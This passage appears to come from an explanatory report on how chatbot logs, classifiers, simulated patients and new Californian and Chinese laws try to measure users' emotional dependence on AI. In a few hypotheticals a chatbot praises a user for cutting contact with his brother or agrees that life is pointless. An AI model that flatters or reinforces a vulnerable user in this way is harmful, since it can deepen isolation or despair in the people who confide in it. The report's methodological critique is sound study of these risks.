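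The researchers also compared the labels with short survey answers from about 400 people who held most of their conversations in English. Those who agreed with "I consider ChatGPT to be a friend" had more conversations flagged for signs such as affection and seeking support. This is useful evidence that the labels measure warmth towards ChatGPT, because a survey and a classifier make different kinds of mistakes. It doesn't show that the labels measure harm, since the survey was mainly about how people saw ChatGPT, and a person can consider it a friend without being worse off.

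In the four-week ChatGPT trial, participants who were lonelier at the start, as measured by items from the established UCLA loneliness scale, tended to show more emotional cues in their conversations. The classifiers therefore pick up something related to loneliness, but this loneliness came before the trial, so the trial's conversations can't have caused it.

The trial also shows that comparing ordinary logs can mislead. In a preliminary sample of 398,707 conversations, most classifiers flagged voice conversations three to ten times as often as text conversations. But when the researchers randomly assigned people to voice or text in the trial, the chatbot's messages contained emotional cues more often in text. People who want a personal conversation may choose voice, which would explain much of the difference in ordinary use.

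Researchers can also use logs to follow the same person for months. For power users with at least 14 days of use, Phang and colleagues fitted a straight line to each user's daily share of flagged conversations. Most lines were flat or fell, while a minority rose. They could not tell whether the rises came from ChatGPT's behaviour or from events in users' lives.

### The estimate of 0.15 per cent

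OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.15 per cent of all ChatGPT users active in a given week, and 0.03 per cent of all messages, indicate "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT". If the 0.15 per cent still applies to about 900 million weekly users, that is roughly 1.35 million people.

The article describes the concern as potential signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. A chat log is much better evidence of the attachment than of harm to the rest of the person's life. A woman who tells ChatGPT every night that she loves it may also have a job she likes and a house full of people at weekends, and she has no reason to mention either in the chat.

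The number of users is also much more sensitive to false alarms than the number of messages. Suppose 100,000 people send 50 messages each in a week, and one flagged message is enough to count a person. OpenAI's percentages would then mean 1,500 flagged messages from 150 people. If 100 of those messages were false alarms, each from a different person with no other flagged message, they would account for 7 per cent of the flagged messages but two-thirds of the flagged people. OpenAI doesn't explain how it gets from messages to users, so this example only illustrates how large the error could be.

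A weekly figure also can't show how many people are affected over a year. The yearly share could range from 0.15 per cent, if the same people appear every week, to about 7.8 per cent, if different people appear each week. The low end would suggest lasting attachment in a small group, and the high end brief episodes in a much larger one.

OpenAI acknowledges that its system must accept some false positives to find a useful share of cases, but does not report the system's precision or recall. The article reports 71 to 77 per cent agreement among clinicians, but they were judging whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable, not whether users were attached or unwell.

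Some of the agreement could also be due to chance. If two clinicians each approved half of the replies at random, they would agree 50 per cent of the time. If each approved 80 per cent at random, they would agree 68 per cent of the time. Agreement of 74 per cent would therefore give a kappa, which corrects for chance, of 0.48 in the first case but only 0.19 in the second.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) also reports scores for replies. On a test of emotional reliance, the share of replies that broke no rule rose from 50.7 per cent in the August version of ChatGPT's default model to 97.6 per cent in the October version. Other language models graded the replies. OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the earlier score was bound to be low. The improvement may be real, but it concerns what ChatGPT writes in difficult test conversations and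 can't show that fewer users became dependent.

| | Classifiers built with MIT | Estimate of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for labelling | Published in full | Described briefly |
| Evidence of accuracy | A small internal check and a comparison with survey answers | No precision or recall given |
| Conversations | Private | Private |
| What outsiders can do | Run the same instructions on other logs | Compare later estimates, if the method stays the same |

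Outside researchers could apply the published instructions to conversations that users donate, then interview those users to see whether the labels match their accounts. They can't repeat the October estimate. A later fall from 0.15 per cent would also be hard to interpret, since OpenAI warns that changes in its tools may mean future figures can't be compared with past ones.

### What logs add and what they leave out

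Logs record the date and length of each conversation, which people remember poorly. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate why dates matter with a user who mentions mental health problems ten times. Ten mentions in one conversation may be curiosity, but ten mentions spread over weekly sessions may be a sign of growing risk, even if the amount of text is the same.

A monthly questionnaire can't recover such a sequence, or reliably recover what the chatbot wrote. If a user says that he has stopped seeing his brother, the log shows whether the chatbot encouraged him to call his brother or praised him for cutting contact. That helps establish how a conversation might have done harm, though the brother may have been violent, in which case cutting contact wasn't harmful.

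What people say about their chatbot use can also differ from their recorded use. In the surveys by Phang and colleagues, randomly chosen users reported slightly more reliance on ChatGPT for casual conversation than power users did, although power users' conversations contained more emotional cues. This is weak evidence of misreporting, because the people who chose to answer may have been unusual. The experiment in which people gave up AI assistants found a similar mismatch between reported and recorded use.

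Studies of phones and social media have generally found only a moderate correlation between reported and logged use. If the correlation for chatbots were 0.4, and the errors in people's reports were random, a true correlation of 0.20 between use and loneliness would appear as only 0.08 (0.4 × 0.20). Errors that depend on mood could instead create or exaggerate a link between use and harm, because a lonely person may overestimate how many evenings they spent on the chatbot.

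Usage logs are incomplete too. A company sees only the use of its own product, so a man who asks ChatGPT about his taxes and tells a companion app about problems in his marriage will look untroubled to OpenAI. If he disappears from the log, he may have recovered, changed apps or gone into hospital. Logs also record how long he spent chatting, but not what he would otherwise have done with that time.

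The most serious gap is that a user may be in a psychological state without voicing it, as Mitchell and colleagues point out. Even when signs are present, OpenAI says they can be subtle, spread across messages or buried in ordinary conversation. Of two equally depressed users, only the one who writes about it will be flagged, so a chatbot that encourages users to confide in it will seem to have more depressed users than a cold one, even if it does them good.

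Some researchers go further and use a model to estimate a person's score on a psychological scale from their writing. Mitchell and colleagues consider estimates that haven't been properly validated to be weak approximations that hold only in a particular context. They also warn that this work has a Western bias. A model that learned to recognise depression from Americans who write openly about sadness could miss it in someone who complains only of headaches and tiredness.

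Most long-term logs belong to companies, and people who donate theirs may not be typical users. The donors in the Character.AI study, for example, were unusually unhappy. Participants who know that researchers will read their conversations may also write differently. The strongest design would collect complete logs from consenting participants and regularly give the same people questionnaires or interviews about the rest of their lives.

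### Simulated patients

Researchers can't ethically expose a suicidal person to a chatbot they suspect of being dangerous, so some have a language model play the vulnerable user. In studies such as EmoAgent (2025), the model receives a description of a person, such as a lonely 30-year-old with depression. It answers a clinical questionnaire in that role, talks to the chatbot being tested, and then answers the questionnaire again. If the PHQ-9 score rises from 12 to 16, the researchers record a deterioration.

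A four-point rise in a simulated patient's PHQ-9 score is a language model's judgement of the conversation, expressed in the units of a depression scale. The PHQ-9 covers the past two weeks, including sleep and appetite, but a simulated patient has no such experience to report. For the second set of answers, the model guesses what such a person might say after such a conversation. The guess may be sensible if the chatbot has just agreed that life is pointless, but it does not measure a change in anyone's depression.

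The change in score also depends on the model that plays the patient:

change in score = response to the chatbot's messages + the simulator's own drift + random variation

A simulator that tends to make sad characters sadder as a conversation goes on will produce deterioration with any chatbot. Random variation can also make simulated patients appear to get worse. If repeated answers from an unchanged simulated patient have an SD of 2 points, about 43 per cent of the patients will score at least one point worse the second time. In that case, finding that a third of simulated patients got worse would not be evidence of harm.

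Researchers can address part of this by testing the same simulated patients with a deliberately neutral chatbot, or with no conversation between the two questionnaires. If patients worsen much more with one chatbot than with another, the chatbots probably behaved differently. Simulation is therefore a reasonable way to find dangerous replies before a product reaches the public, and a company could compare two versions of its model overnight.

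The simulations can't establish how real people would respond. Mitchell and colleagues note that most simulations cover only a few sessions, that longer ones tend to become unrealistic, and that instructions to play a particular kind of person can bring out stereotypes. A real user might laugh at the chatbot, close the app or ring a friend. A simulation also can't reveal a risk that is absent from the model's training data. Before using simulated scores to forecast human harm, researchers would have to show that those scores predict the later scores of real people who had similar conversations.

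### Laws that require detection

Two governments have passed rules that assume companies can recognise distress or dependence in their users. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), signed in October, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. Operators must have a protocol that refers users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The law also requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation".

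It doesn't specify a method, define "evidence-based" or set a minimum accuracy. It also doesn't say whether an operator should ask users about suicidal thoughts or infer them from messages. Operators could ask using an established instrument such as the Columbia scale, though a version that psychologists tested in clinics may work differently in a pop-up window. If they infer suicidal thoughts instead, evidence that a classifier recognises explicit statements would not be enough, because many people in danger don't make any. OpenAI's October article calls the detection of such conversations "an ongoing area of research".

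From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued, along with their protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. California will publish data from these reports. An earlier version of the law, described in a California Assembly analysis, would have required two more informative counts: how often the operator detected suicidal thoughts, and how often the chatbot raised the subject itself. It would also have required regular independent audits. The final law omits both counts and the audits.

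The number of referrals will be hard to interpret. Suppose two apps each report 5,000, but one has 50,000 users and the other has 5 million. The published figures won't show the difference, because the law limits the reports to listed items, which don't include the number of users. One person may also account for dozens of referrals. An app that misses most suicidal users will report a low number and look safer than an app that finds them.

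The Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025) published draft rules for comment. The rules would have required providers to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence on the product, and to intervene when they found extreme emotions or addiction.

The final measures took effect on 15 July 2026. They no longer contain the general duty to assess dependence, according to *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese translation of the full text by the law firm City-Yuwa. But providers still need to assess dependence to meet other duties. Article 10 requires them to be able to warn of the risk of excessive dependence. Article 18 requires providers that discover a tendency towards excessive dependence or addiction to remind the user, for example in a pop-up window, that the content comes from AI. The measures don't define excessive dependence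 or say how to recognise it.

The only precise threshold is for time, as providers must remind users to watch their time after every two hours of continuous use. This is easy to measure from logs, but a person who talks to a companion for 110 minutes five times a day would never reach the threshold, while someone who spends a single Sunday on a long role-play would. Providers must also submit safety assessments to regulators in some cases, such as when they launch a service or reach a million registered users. The assessments cover usage time and the handling of crises, but Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* points out that dependence isn't a separate category.

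A company that wanted to comply by measuring dependence could train a classifier to predict scores on one of the dependence scales, but none of those scales appears to be clinically validated, and the classifier would add its own errors. Companies can also avoid measuring dependence by withdrawing the product. According to Just Security, Doubao and Qwen, China's two largest consumer AI apps, shut down their user-built personas around the date the measures took effect. Users lost their companions whether or not they were heavily dependent on them, while smaller apps kept running.
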